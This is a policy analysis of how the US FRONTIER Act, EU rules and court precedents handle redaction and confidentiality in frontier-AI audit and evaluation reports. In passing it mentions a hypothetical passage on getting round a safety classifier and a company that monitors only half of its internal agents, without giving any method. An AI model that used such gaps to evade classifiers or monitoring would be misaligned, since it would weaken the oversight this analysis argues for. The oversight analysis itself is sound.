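The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on audits and licensed verifiers, lets developers remove secrets from the reports they publish. In a verifier's report, they may redact only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". They must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The rule for annual audit reports allows redactions on similar grounds and also requires a justification, but it does not limit redactions to what is reasonably necessary.

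If a report covered the model that scored 23% on the virus test, above its developer's limit of 20%, the developer could rightly remove the test questions and answers to protect public safety. It could also remove its method of filtering biological data, as a trade secret, and a passage explaining how to get round a classifier. It would have no good grounds for removing the score, or the finding that staff skipped a repeat test because they ran out of time. The bill does not require developers to restore a passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies, so the public might never learn about the classifier's weakness, even after the company had fixed it.

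The bill gives each group of readers a different version:

| Document | Public | State attorneys general who opt in | U.S. Attorney General | Under Secretary of Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit report | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Unredacted |
| Verifier's regular report | Redacted | Redacted | Unredacted, on request | Unredacted |
| Materials behind the verifier's report | No access | No access | On request | On request |
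| Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | No access | Full access | No express right | Full access |

Some of this looks like careless drafting. One provision requires developers to send the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, while another requires them to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. State attorneys general can receive incident reports, but the bill does not mention the U.S. Attorney General as a recipient.

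If the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks too much of a verifier's report has been redacted, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days and may read the full text to do so. Researchers and journalists cannot request a review, and the bill has no such procedure for audit reports. An unjustified redaction would breach the duty to publish the verifier's report properly and could bring the same daily fine as refusing the verifier access.

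The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and the materials behind them from the Freedom of Information Act when the Under Secretary holds them. It does not exempt incident reports or unredacted audit reports, whose protection would depend on the general rule in *Argus Leader*. That rule would probably protect most of them, especially because the bill describes the reporting system as confidential. Copies held by the states are less protected from disclosure because state public-records laws would govern them.

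### Publishing what inspectors find

All these rules limit what happens to a secret after somebody has seen it. BSA wanted the Commission to remove source code and model weights from its list altogether, partly because the information could reach competitors. But developers already share secrets with cloud companies and contractors under confidentiality agreements. The risk to trade secrets may justify leaving a training method out of a particular request, but it is a poor reason to rule out a whole category of evidence in advance.

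BSA also fears that an EU demand for weights would encourage similar demands from countries with weaker security or courts. The EU cannot prevent this, but a government that wanted a foreign company's weights would have little need for a European precedent. BSA also objects that without access logs, a provider cannot check whether the Commission used its access only for the evaluation. The logs might also be the only proof of who took a secret, and xAI's failed suit suggests how much that proof matters.

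Confidentiality can also protect a developer from criticism it deserves. Under *Argus Leader*, a bad test result could count as confidential if the company always keeps such results private and the government has promised secrecy, even if no competitor could use it. Three justices would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that an industry body had given it voluntarily, partly because the reports might stop coming if the public could read them. That concern is reasonable for voluntary reports but much weaker where the law requires companies to provide the information.

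The FRONTIER Act does not define "risk-prevention mechanisms", and nearly every safety practice could be one. A company that monitored only half of its internal agents could argue that publishing this would help attackers. That might be true for a month or two while it extended the monitoring, but the public has a strong interest in knowing how long the company left the other half unmonitored. Congress could give each redaction an expiry date that the developer must ask to extend.

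California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also exempt trade secrets from what developers must publish. Hattingh thinks the exemption makes the two laws easier to defend in court than AB 2013, but warns that, among other problems, outsiders cannot tell a real secret from an excuse. Even a determined evaluator may be unable to help them, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

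Uuk proposed publishing summaries of the Commission's evaluations with legitimate trade secrets left out, but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. EU citizens may request the Commission's documents, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

Drug regulation offers a more open model. The European Medicines Agency has removed some commercially confidential passages from clinical trial reports and released the rest, although drug companies wanted to keep the reports entirely secret. The Court of Justice upheld this approach in 2020 in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, which requires a company to explain specifically how releasing each disputed passage would harm it.

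AI supervisors could apply the same test. They could nearly always publish whether a model exceeded the developer's own limits, whether the developer has fixed the problems they found, and what it refused to show them, since none of this would help a competitor train a better model.
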